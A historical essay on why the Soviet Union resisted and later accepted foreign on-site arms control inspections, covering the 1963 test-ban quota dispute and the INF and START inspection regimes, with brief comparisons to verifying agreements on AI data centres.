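In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began to accept some foreign observers on its soil. It planned to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging a canal, and these could have provided cover for weapons tests. A treaty with the United States in May 1976 therefore limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the limit the two countries had already set for weapons tests. A group of explosions could exceed that total, but seismographs abroad could not easily distinguish the individual blasts. In those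 cases, the treaty gave the other side the right to send observers with measuring instruments.

The treaty called the observers "designated personnel" and allowed them to visit only a declared site at an agreed time. The host's own staff would take any photographs they asked for. A remote blasting site had little for them to see apart from the blasting. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990. The Soviet Union had stopped its peaceful explosions by then, so the observers never went. Even so, Moscow had agreed in writing to accept foreign inspection on Soviet territory under some conditions.

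Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on a complete test ban went further between 1977 and 1980. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to host ten seismic stations that met a common standard. It also accepted that another party could request an inspection after a suspicious tremor, although the host could refuse if it gave its reasons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets argued against making such visits mandatory because inspectors would obtain information irrelevant to verification, "in short, espionage".

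Much of the remaining disagreement was about equal treatment and equipment. Moscow insisted that Britain accept ten stations too, though Britain was much smaller and had offered to accept one. The Americans wanted tamper-proof instruments that would send data out continuously, and the two sides had not settled who would supply them when the talks lapsed in late 1980.

In June 1982, the Soviet Union proposed a chemical weapons ban with regular international inspections, perhaps up to an agreed quota, at sites where states destroyed their stocks or made the small permitted amounts of the most poisonous chemicals. Inspectors could watch nerve gas being destroyed at a declared factory, but they would still need the host's permission to visit a suspected site. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) reprints these terms and gives the official Soviet account, in which they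 are part of a Soviet struggle for disarmament going back to the 1920s.

### Why Moscow kept refusing

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear espionage. A year after it rejected Open Skies, American U-2 aircraft began photographing it without permission. According to a top secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited by Coe and Vaynman, the main Soviet worry was military, since access might reveal targets and improve an American strike on Soviet weapons. Soviet concessions support this. In 1959, Moscow accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no weapons to protect, and its later offers concerned isolated or declared sites. If Moscow had objected to foreign inspectors in principle, it would not have accepted or offered these inspections.

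Secrecy also hid the Soviet Union's weakness in long-range missiles. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out rockets like sausages, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. On 21 September 1961, the day after Zorin's letter, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Inspectors counting retained arms would have exposed the bluff, as satellites did. But this explanation is much weaker for the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States and still would not let anyone visit them.

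A closed society also has more to lose than an open one from the same inspection. In 1951, the CIA tried to estimate which side would gain more from mutual inspection. It expected inspectors on both sides to pick up incidental information on economic conditions, training and the quality of equipment, and the United States to gain relatively more of it because the Soviet system revealed so little. But the CIA thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, so the balance depended on the site. The 1963 paper also noted the political objection that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. Better protection for military secrets would not have removed this objection.

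The Soviet Union sometimes refused inspectors because it was doing what an agreement would forbid. This was the case in 1946, and again after 1972, when it joined the ban on biological weapons and secretly built up an enormous programme to make them.

The charge that the West designed its proposals to be refused is partly true. Eisenhower recalled years later that he had known Moscow would reject Open Skies. In 1970, the United States offered to ban multiple warheads on condition of on-site inspection, a condition some of its own officials thought would kill the idea. The Soviet Union countered with a production ban that nobody could have verified. A senior American official admitted that inspecting inventories under the missile freeze proposed in 1964 "was really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". At one stage in those talks, Moscow itself proposed inspecting declared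 missiles and the factories that made them.

But the charge of insincerity does not fit every American offer. In October 1955, Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he could accept the Soviet control posts alongside the flights, and Bulganin did not take up the offer. Still, because some offers were insincere, a Soviet refusal often shows only that Moscow rejected very broad access, which Washington might have rejected too. The 1976 treaty is better evidence of how much inspection Moscow would accept, because the Americans had asked for something narrow and would have had to admit Soviet observers on the same terms.

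## The inspection quota that blocked a full test ban in 1963

Under Khrushchev, the Soviet Union came closest to accepting foreign inspectors during the talks on banning nuclear tests. It twice offered to allow up to three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors on its territory. The United States had once asked for about twenty a year and by early 1963 had come down to seven. The two sides got no closer, and the treaty they signed that August left underground testing legal.

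The talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), this moratorium lasted nearly three years, despite doubts about verification and pressure at home to resume testing. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again.

### Why underground tests needed inspectors

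A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the tester's borders. The sound of an underwater explosion travels across oceans, and by 1963 the United States was preparing satellites to watch for explosions in space. An underground test usually traps most of its debris in the rock, so other countries can detect it mainly by its tremor. Seismic stations then could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. To confirm a test, inspectors had to visit the site, look for a drill hole or disturbed ground, and perhaps drill for radioactive rock.

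Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a control system. They proposed about 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which would distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. The experts thought this method would identify most earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They expected 20 to 100 tremors of that strength to remain unexplained worldwide each year, and inspectors could visit those sites.

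That autumn the United States set off several more nuclear explosions under the Nevada desert, and in January 1959 it announced that the system would work less well than the experts had thought. The first movement of the ground was harder to read at a distance. The explosions had also produced weaker signals than expected, so a five-kiloton test would resemble a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common. The number of unexplained tremors might be ten times higher. The Soviet delegation saw this as an attempt to reopen a question that the experts had settled.

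Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another doubt in 1959 when he calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the earth far less than the same bomb packed tightly in rock. A tightly packed bomb crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave, but in a large enough cavity the hot gas has room to expand, and its pressure is too low to crush the walls. Latter's figures suggested that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300, which would make a 20-kiloton bomb look like 70 tons of explosive. When the United States tested the idea in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal fell by a factor of about 70.

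The main difficulty in hiding a test was digging the cavity to muffle it. By a common rule of thumb, a cavity in salt needs a radius of about 25 metres to muffle one kiloton, and its volume must grow in proportion to the explosion. To hide five kilotons, a cheating state would have to remove over 700,000 tonnes of salt without anyone noticing. Daley notes that opponents of a full ban could assume favourable geology and successful concealment, while supporters stressed how difficult concealment would be. More inspections would have done little to settle this argument, because inspectors were to go where instruments had recorded a tremor, and the instruments might miss a well-muffled test.

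Later research strengthened the case for a ban. By 1962 an American programme called Vela had improved detection and found that earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes were too high. Romania's delegate in Geneva seized on the correction, quoting American politicians and officials who had admitted to "a monumental error" based on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936. The American delegate answered that his government had used the best data it had.

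### From twenty inspections to seven

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota while visiting Moscow in early 1959. It would spare the two sides from arguing over whether each tremor deserved an inspection, and it would let the Soviet Union limit how much foreigners could see. Khrushchev took up the idea that spring. Washington objected at first that the number had to follow from scientific facts rather than be a purely political choice.

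Time's *world test ban chronology* dates the first disagreement over numbers to August 1960, when Moscow offered three inspections and the United States asked for 20. The Americans later adopted a sliding scale of one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Their chief delegate, Arthur Dean, described it in a letter sent as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Soviet scientists had said their country had at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, but the scale was capped at 20 inspections, the number for 100 tremors.

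In November 1961, Moscow withdrew its offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In July 1962, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev would accept at most one or two inspections a year, and probably none. In his message, which the U.S. State Department reprints in its *Editorial Note* on his last talks in Moscow, Thompson described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate Soviet missiles.

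Khrushchev nevertheless renewed the offer on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He would accept two or three inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), dated 28 December, Kennedy welcomed this but pointed out that the United States had just reduced the number of inspections it wanted from 12 to 20 down to eight to ten, and that he had hoped for a similar move from Moscow. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to a quota only for the sake of a treaty. In his view, he had already made a concession and there was no technical reason to make another.

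American and Soviet officials held ten private meetings that month, and the British joined them partway through. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings records that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations but would not clarify its views on verification. The Soviets broke off the meetings on 31 January and moved the subject to the 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. American officials guessed that Moscow still wanted a treaty and hoped the other countries there would press Washington for better terms. By February the American figure for the inspection quota was seven.

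### The number Moscow thought it had heard

Khrushchev seems to have believed that three inspections would be enough. According to Kennedy's letter, Khrushchev thought Dean had told the deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept between two and four. Dean insisted that the only figure he had given was eight to ten.

The two men had talked in New York on 30 October and 7 November 1962. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, gave the official American account to the Geneva conference the following March, and the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* preserves it. In that account, Dean spoke of "a small number" of inspections on 30 October, without giving a figure, and said eight to ten on 7 November. Afterwards a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, checked the number by repeating "eight to ten" to Dean's colleague, who confirmed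 it.

Dean's own letter differs slightly from Foster's version. Dean remembered answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three inspections would do. In Foster's version, Kuznetsov was still rejecting all inspection that day. Both accounts are American, and both date from after the quarrel began. But they agree that Dean never offered three, and Timerbaev's question is a convincing detail. The word "small" may have caused some of the trouble. Dean recalled that he decided to give a figure because Kuznetsov brought the word up at the November meeting. The Soviet government had once offered three inspections itself, so it could easily have taken "a small number" to mean three.

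Soviet leaders also believed they had heard a low number of inspections from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. The evidence is a chain of recollections. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, went to Moscow in December 1962 on a private mission for the Vatican. Cousins recalled in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (1971) that Kennedy had complained to him before the trip that Soviet leaders were too suspicious to accept even minimal inspection. In Moscow, a Soviet official named Zhukov told Cousins that Wiesner had said two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov added that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy towards the West, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. Cousins reported this to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, whose notes are in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between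 Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

*Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig 2016), an edition of Khrushchev's conversations, states that Khrushchev told Cousins he was ready for three inspections. According to Cousins's later account, when the two met again in April 1963, Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three on the understanding that this would bring a treaty. He said the American answer had made him look foolish and that he did not intend to ask the Council again.

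Kennedy took the grievance seriously, though it could have been an act for an American visitor. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer* records him saying that Kuznetsov had got the number three from Dean, perhaps through language difficulties, and that Khrushchev was now offended. Even if the belief was mistaken, it made any figure above three look like a new demand.

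### What each inspection would have involved

In March 1963, Rusk said that the argument over figures was highly theoretical when nobody had answered the question "the number of what?" The American delegate Charles Stelle gave the US answer a few days later, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963).

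The other side would choose which tremor to inspect. It would first have to submit readings from at least four seismic stations locating the tremor, and state that the treaty's criteria could not identify it as natural. Tremors more than 60 kilometres deep would not qualify. The inspectors could search an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres, down from the 700 to 800 that the Americans had mentioned earlier. Seven inspections a year would have opened at most 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02 per cent of Soviet territory.

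Within that area, though, the inspectors would have had considerable freedom. In the Soviet Union, an American or Briton would have led the team, and about 14 American and British technicians would have made up at least half of it. The other members would have come from countries outside the two military alliances. The team could have flown low over the area, searched on and below the ground with its own instruments, and drilled if its leader gave notice within five weeks. The host could have sent as many observers as there were inspectors.

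The host could also exclude a sensitive defence installation from the search if it explained why in a report. The other side could then continue the inspection around the installation or cancel the visit without using up any of its quota, and it could treat abuse of this rule as grounds for leaving the treaty. This was an early form of managed access. It gave weak protection to a government worried about its missiles, because the Americans would learn from every exclusion that something important was there.

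Stelle explained that because the quota had shrunk to fewer than ten, each inspection had to deter and reassure as much as possible. The Americans therefore asked more of each inspection, which partly made up for asking for fewer. Khrushchev wanted to limit where inspectors went as well as how often. According to Kennedy's reply, he had implied that they should visit only earthquake zones. Kennedy would not agree, because a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind. He offered to accept reasonable precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to the site.

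The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to fix the quota first and expected the rest to follow. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *ENDC/PV.119*, Czechoslovakia's delegate called the quota "the main element". The Americans and British wanted to define an inspection before agreeing on a number. Kennedy and Macmillan described this as an impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev, which the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. They suggested trying a single quota covering several years, an idea from the neutral countries. If the quota had been 15 inspections over three years, for example, a government could have used eight in a year with many suspicious events and kept seven for the other two years.

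### What four more inspections would have bought

Suppose inspectors choose at random from a year's unexplained tremors. If there are N tremors, k of them are really secret tests, and the quota is q, the chance that the inspectors visit at least one secret test is

1 − C(N − k, q) / C(N, q),

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from N. When there is only one secret test, this comes to q/N. The table uses the ends of Dean's range, 60 and 100 tremors, and counts the secret tests among them.

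| Inspections a year | One secret test, 60 tremors | One secret test, 100 tremors | Ten secret tests, 60 tremors | Ten secret tests, 100 tremors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 43% | 27% |
| 7 | 12% | 7% | 74% | 53% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% | 99% | 90% |

A government planning a single secret test would have had little to fear from either three or seven inspections a year. But developing a new weapon usually takes several tests, and for a series of ten, the difference between three and seven inspections was large. With seven, inspectors would probably have visited at least one of the test sites within the year.

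Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors rather than choose at random. If satellite photographs and other intelligence narrowed the list from 60 tremors to 20, the chance of reaching the site of a single secret test would rise to 15 per cent with three visits and 35 per cent with seven. But a team might search the right 500 square kilometres and still miss the hole. If it found the evidence only half the time, the chance of catching the test would halve.

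Dean had another objection to a very small quota. He told Kuznetsov that with two or three visits a year, the United States would really have only one, because it could never risk running out. A country that wanted to cheat could wait until the last visit had been used. The proposed multi-year quota would have eased this problem, except near the end of the period.

None of these figures shows that seven inspections were enough or that three were too few. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much risk of undetected cheating each government should accept. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration was itself divided over how many inspections it needed.

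A quota for inspecting data centres would involve the same arithmetic, but inspectors would have less evidence, because a secret training run would produce no signal like a tremor to distinguish it from ordinary computing.

### Whether a number would have been enough

Any treaty also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kennedy mentioned the "concern of our Congress" in his December letter, though he said inspection also mattered for its own sake. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, a record of hearings held during the dispute, promised that the United States would never accept "an illusory set of obligations" on testing. According to Wettig, Kennedy's final figure was six inspections, the fewest he thought he could defend to the Senate, but the American documents give seven.

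The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full ban even on the terms Kennedy was offering, and Senate critics gave them a platform that spring. In May, 34 senators led by Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd proposed a resolution supporting a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which could be enforced without inspectors. Some of them, including Humphrey, would gladly have supported a full ban too, but the resolution gave hesitant senators an easier treaty to vote for. If Kennedy had settled on five inspections, he would have had to defend a number lower than the one he had called necessary, over the objections of his own generals.

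The Soviet side might not have held to such a bargain either. On 10 June 1963, Khrushchev told Harold Wilson, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that he would not agree to inspection. According to the Soviet record in Wettig's edition, he said that the West had in mind inspections with drilling, and that "we will never" accept that. When Wilson suggested using inspectors from neutral countries, Khrushchev answered that in matters of defence the Soviet Union relied only on itself. By then he had reason to be angry about the number of inspections, but his objections to drilling and neutral inspectors did not depend on whether the quota was three or seven.

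Kennedy told Adenauer he thought Khrushchev's real problem was China, which was working on its own bomb and would not join a ban. Khrushchev gave another reason in March, when he told the British ambassador that no disarmament agreement was thinkable before a German peace treaty. That was plainly a bargaining position, because he signed the partial test ban five months later without a German treaty.

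Agreeing on five inspections would probably have moved the deadlock to the details of the visits, and any resulting treaty would have faced a doubtful vote in the Senate. Stelle's terms and Khrushchev's remarks about drilling suggest that the next argument would have been just as hard. There is still a case that agreeing on a number would have been enough. Khrushchev had accepted inspection in principle and agreed to move two of the seismic stations to suit Kennedy. Kennedy and Macmillan wrote in April that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". The West also never tested the Soviet claim that everything else would be easy once the quota was fixed.

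### The partial ban

On the day Wilson heard this refusal, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War in a speech at American University in Washington. Wilson's colleague Patrick Gordon Walker asked Khrushchev whether he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Khrushchev saw some merit in the idea but still wanted to settle the underground question. Three weeks later, in East Berlin, he publicly accepted a partial ban.

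The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Khrushchev formally withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, and the envoys saw no use in arguing. They said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step. Harriman suggested that scientists from both sides keep discussing how to identify underground tests. The department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records him saying that American scientists still considered inspection necessary.

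The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It had no inspectors and relied on national technical means. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy had promised an active programme of underground testing.

The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and with it much of the popular pressure for a full ban. The United States carried out about 700 more nuclear tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500, all underground.

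## Why Moscow accepted intrusive inspections after 1985

In 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections a year. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet missile factory and began checking the lorries and railway wagons that left it. Moscow made most of the necessary concessions in 1986 and 1987, soon after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. The early ones required little of Moscow, and only the later ones covered missile bases and factories.

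### The first concessions, 1986 and 1987

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that every country give up its nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. He accepted that on-site inspections, as well as national technical means, would verify the cuts, and he offered international inspection of the destruction of chemical weapons plants. This conceded the principle of intrusive inspection but committed him to very little, since nobody could inspect anything until there was a treaty. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta 2021) found that Soviet diplomacy did not profoundly change course in the months that followed.

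Scientists were the first foreigners to benefit. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up three seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans had installed their first instruments by July. Khrushchev had also offered three stations in 1962, but those were to be unmanned.

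The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, according to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history of the joint monitoring project. The government overruled them, but it still protected its secrets by keeping the Americans out of the test site itself. At first there were no explosions to record because the Soviet Union had suspended its tests. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. Soviet seismologists had less access on their return visit in November 1986. The US State Department barred them from the whole of Nevada, so they had to choose the sites for their own stations from a distance.

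The agreement reached in Stockholm in September 1986 was the first to give foreign governments a right of entry. Thirty-five states had been negotiating there since January 1984 to reduce the risk of a surprise attack in Europe. OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Any participating state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they could inspect for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both.

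The inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union west of the Urals, but the host could keep them out of military installations and other sensitive places. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, also Khrushchev's figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of its forces deep inside its territory.

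Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm at the end of August 1986 to announce that his country was ready to accept on-site inspections. The conference then nearly failed over whose aircraft the inspectors would use. Moscow wanted them to fly in the host's aircraft with the host's crews. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that NATO governments feared a host could thwart an inspection by supplying a defective plane. The final text required the inspecting and host states to agree on an aircraft. In August 1987, American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil, of an exercise near Minsk.

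The Soviet Union also invited foreigners to two military sites in autumn 1987. In September, three American congressmen spent several hours photographing the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Washington said breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union let them in although it did not admit the breach until 1989. In October it showed foreign diplomats and experts its chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga. It had first acknowledged having chemical weapons only that year. The display left out the new nerve agents, later known as Novichok, that Soviet chemists were developing in secret. Because the Soviet Union chose what to show, the visit was evidence of a change in policy but not of what chemical weapons it had.

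### Inspections under the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

In 1961 Zorin had said that counting the weapons a state kept would be legalised espionage. A total ban removed much of this objection, because neither side would keep any of these missiles and inspectors would mostly see weapons that the host was about to destroy. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) reprints the terms, which provided for five main kinds of inspection.

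| Inspection | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | Check the host's figures at all declared sites except missile factories |
| Elimination | While the host destroyed its missiles | Confirm the destruction |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Confirm that missile activity there had ended |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five | Check current and former missile sites |
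| Continuous | Up to 13 years | Check what left one factory in each country |

The quotas allowed each side 185 short-notice visits over 13 years. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, at Moscow or Irkutsk in the Soviet case. It named the site only after landing, between four and 24 hours later. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The host therefore had at least 20 hours' warning that it would have to open some site, but at most nine hours to prepare the one chosen.

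A team of up to ten people could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but nothing smaller. They could measure a missile from the outside but not open it. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting country. Bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

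The treaty did not allow challenge inspections, so each side relied on satellites to find missiles hidden at undeclared sites. To make satellite monitoring easier, the treaty let either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for mobile long-range missiles and leave the missiles in the open for several hours. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles at the time.

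Moscow made its deepest concession at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, where a factory had made the SS-20, the main Soviet missile banned by the treaty. The factory was still making the longer-range SS-25, which was allowed, and the first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside. Moscow therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant. Every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a single gate, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. They could also X-ray the closed missile canister to check the size of the second stage, which differed between the two missiles. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviets later complained that the X-ray images were several centimetres larger than agreed. The inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with permission.

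Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah. But Magna no longer made the banned American missile, while Votkinsk was a working missile factory, so equal rights exposed more on the Soviet side.

Washington and Moscow could not arrange all the inspections between themselves. Many of the missiles stood in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there needed those countries' consent. Inspections under an AI agreement would likewise need the consent of other countries where American or Chinese companies had put their data centres.

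### Nuclear tests and long-range weapons

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other into the test sites they had closed to the scientists, to compare ways of checking the 150-kiloton limit they had agreed in the 1970s. Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Reagan administration wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Many American seismologists preferred distant seismometers, which Amramina and Pilipenko consider the better method because the cable worked poorly for explosions below about 75 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the cable anyway, even though this let American technicians work close to a Soviet bomb. In 1990 the two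 countries added detailed inspection rules to their testing treaties and ratified them.

START I, which Washington and Moscow signed in July 1991, went further than the INF Treaty. It reduced long-range nuclear forces without abolishing them, so inspectors had to check weapons that the host was keeping, which Moscow had refused to allow since the 1940s. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* set out a dozen kinds of visit and kept American inspectors at Votkinsk. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could pick a deployed missile and count its warheads, which satellites had been unable to do under SALT. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

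### Explaining the change

The best-documented turning point is an August 1986 meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn useful things about American forces. Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him, and he announced the concession in Stockholm despite having opposed it.

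Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take this to mean weaknesses that threatened careers rather than the country. The distinction is not so clear, because evidence that a division is disorganised can help an enemy as well as embarrass the general in charge. The British cabinet had heeded much the same objection from the Admiralty in 1932.

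Gorbachev's authority over the military helps to explain why this objection failed in Moscow. In July 1985 he replaced Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience and gave his negotiators more freedom. Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator in Stockholm with overcoming opposition from the KGB and the generals. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the humiliation to dismiss his defence minister. The dismissal came too late to have caused the Stockholm decision, but it may have made the INF Treaty easier to agree. Gorbachev's authority explains how he could accept inspections but not why he chose to, since Stalin also had the authority to admit inspectors and did not.

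A changed view of the threat seems to have been much of Gorbachev's motive. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace this change to the General Staff. Soviet doctrine expected troops to advance 150 kilometres a day in a European war. Studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they would not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation. By the mid-1970s the planners had stopped believing that anyone could win such a war, though party doctrine kept them from saying so openly. This insight was clearly not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union kept refusing inspectors for another decade.

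Three days after Gorbachev's January 1986 statement, Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev saw no danger in disarming because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a host that does not expect an attack has much less to lose from inspectors learning where its missiles are. This explanation fits the timing better than any other, though the diary records Chernyaev's reading of Gorbachev rather than Gorbachev's own words.

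The same diary entry mentions freeing the country from the burden of the arms race. The CIA estimated in 1978 that the Soviet armed forces took 11 to 13 per cent of national output, and independent scholars put the share at 15 to 17 per cent in the late 1980s. This gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want agreements, and the United States would very probably not have signed the INF Treaty without inspections. But the economy had already been stagnating for years under Brezhnev, who signed SALT II without admitting any inspectors. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple", were a more immediate reason to want the INF Treaty. But they had also arrived before he took power, in late 1983, and the Soviet Union had responded by walking out of the talks.

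The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened on 26 April 1986, a month before the agreement on seismic stations and four months before the decision on Stockholm. Amramina and Pilipenko call it a turning point for nuclear testing because it made Gorbachev's wish to end the tests more believable abroad. Hotta concludes that it was not decisive for Stockholm. It may have weakened the defenders of secrecy, but Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in principle three months before the accident.

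The scientists probably had more influence on testing than on anything else. Their measurements helped show that American officials had overestimated the size of Soviet explosions, and Amramina and Pilipenko credit them with getting the official talks moving again. Soviet censors had been cutting articles on the subject out of Western journals, including those that argued the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. Seismology seems less likely to have persuaded the Politburo to open its army exercises or missile factories to inspectors.

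Moscow also enjoyed embarrassing Washington. In 1987 the chief Soviet INF negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while his side would let them inside. The United States was by then retreating from its own demand for inspections anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some Soviet offers were bluffs. But they also found, in the papers of the senior Soviet arms adviser Vitaly Kataev, that officials seriously considered factory inspections before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. A wish to embarrass Washington could explain Vorontsov's tone, but it hardly explains why Moscow later accepted resident inspectors.

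Something similar had happened on the American side. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, describes Reagan's 1981 proposal to abolish these missiles as partly a way to win support in Congress for new weapons, and the Soviet acceptance six years later as a surprise. A government can propose a treaty expecting the other side to refuse, and still get the treaty if the other side changes its mind.

Much of this account depends on diaries, memoirs and interviews, because the archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed. Participants' judgments also changed over time. Chernyaev was impressed by the January statement when it was issued but later dismissed it as mainly military propaganda. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, called his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*.

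Even the military's position is unclear. Akhromeyev's staff had secretly drafted the January plan, including its inspections, by the summer of 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton think the plan was meant to rid Europe of Western nuclear weapons while preserving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. If so, Akhromeyev could sincerely favour inspections of disarmament that might never happen while opposing inspections of the divisions he commanded.

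### What stayed closed, and how the inspections ended

The Soviet Union continued its secret biological weapons programme throughout these years, and none of the new agreements covered the laboratories. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. Gorbachev knew of it by May 1990 at the latest, when Lev Zaikov, a member of the Politburo, described it to him in a memorandum. American and British experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991 and found their hosts evasive. A government can evidently welcome inspectors at its missile bases while breaking a different treaty elsewhere.

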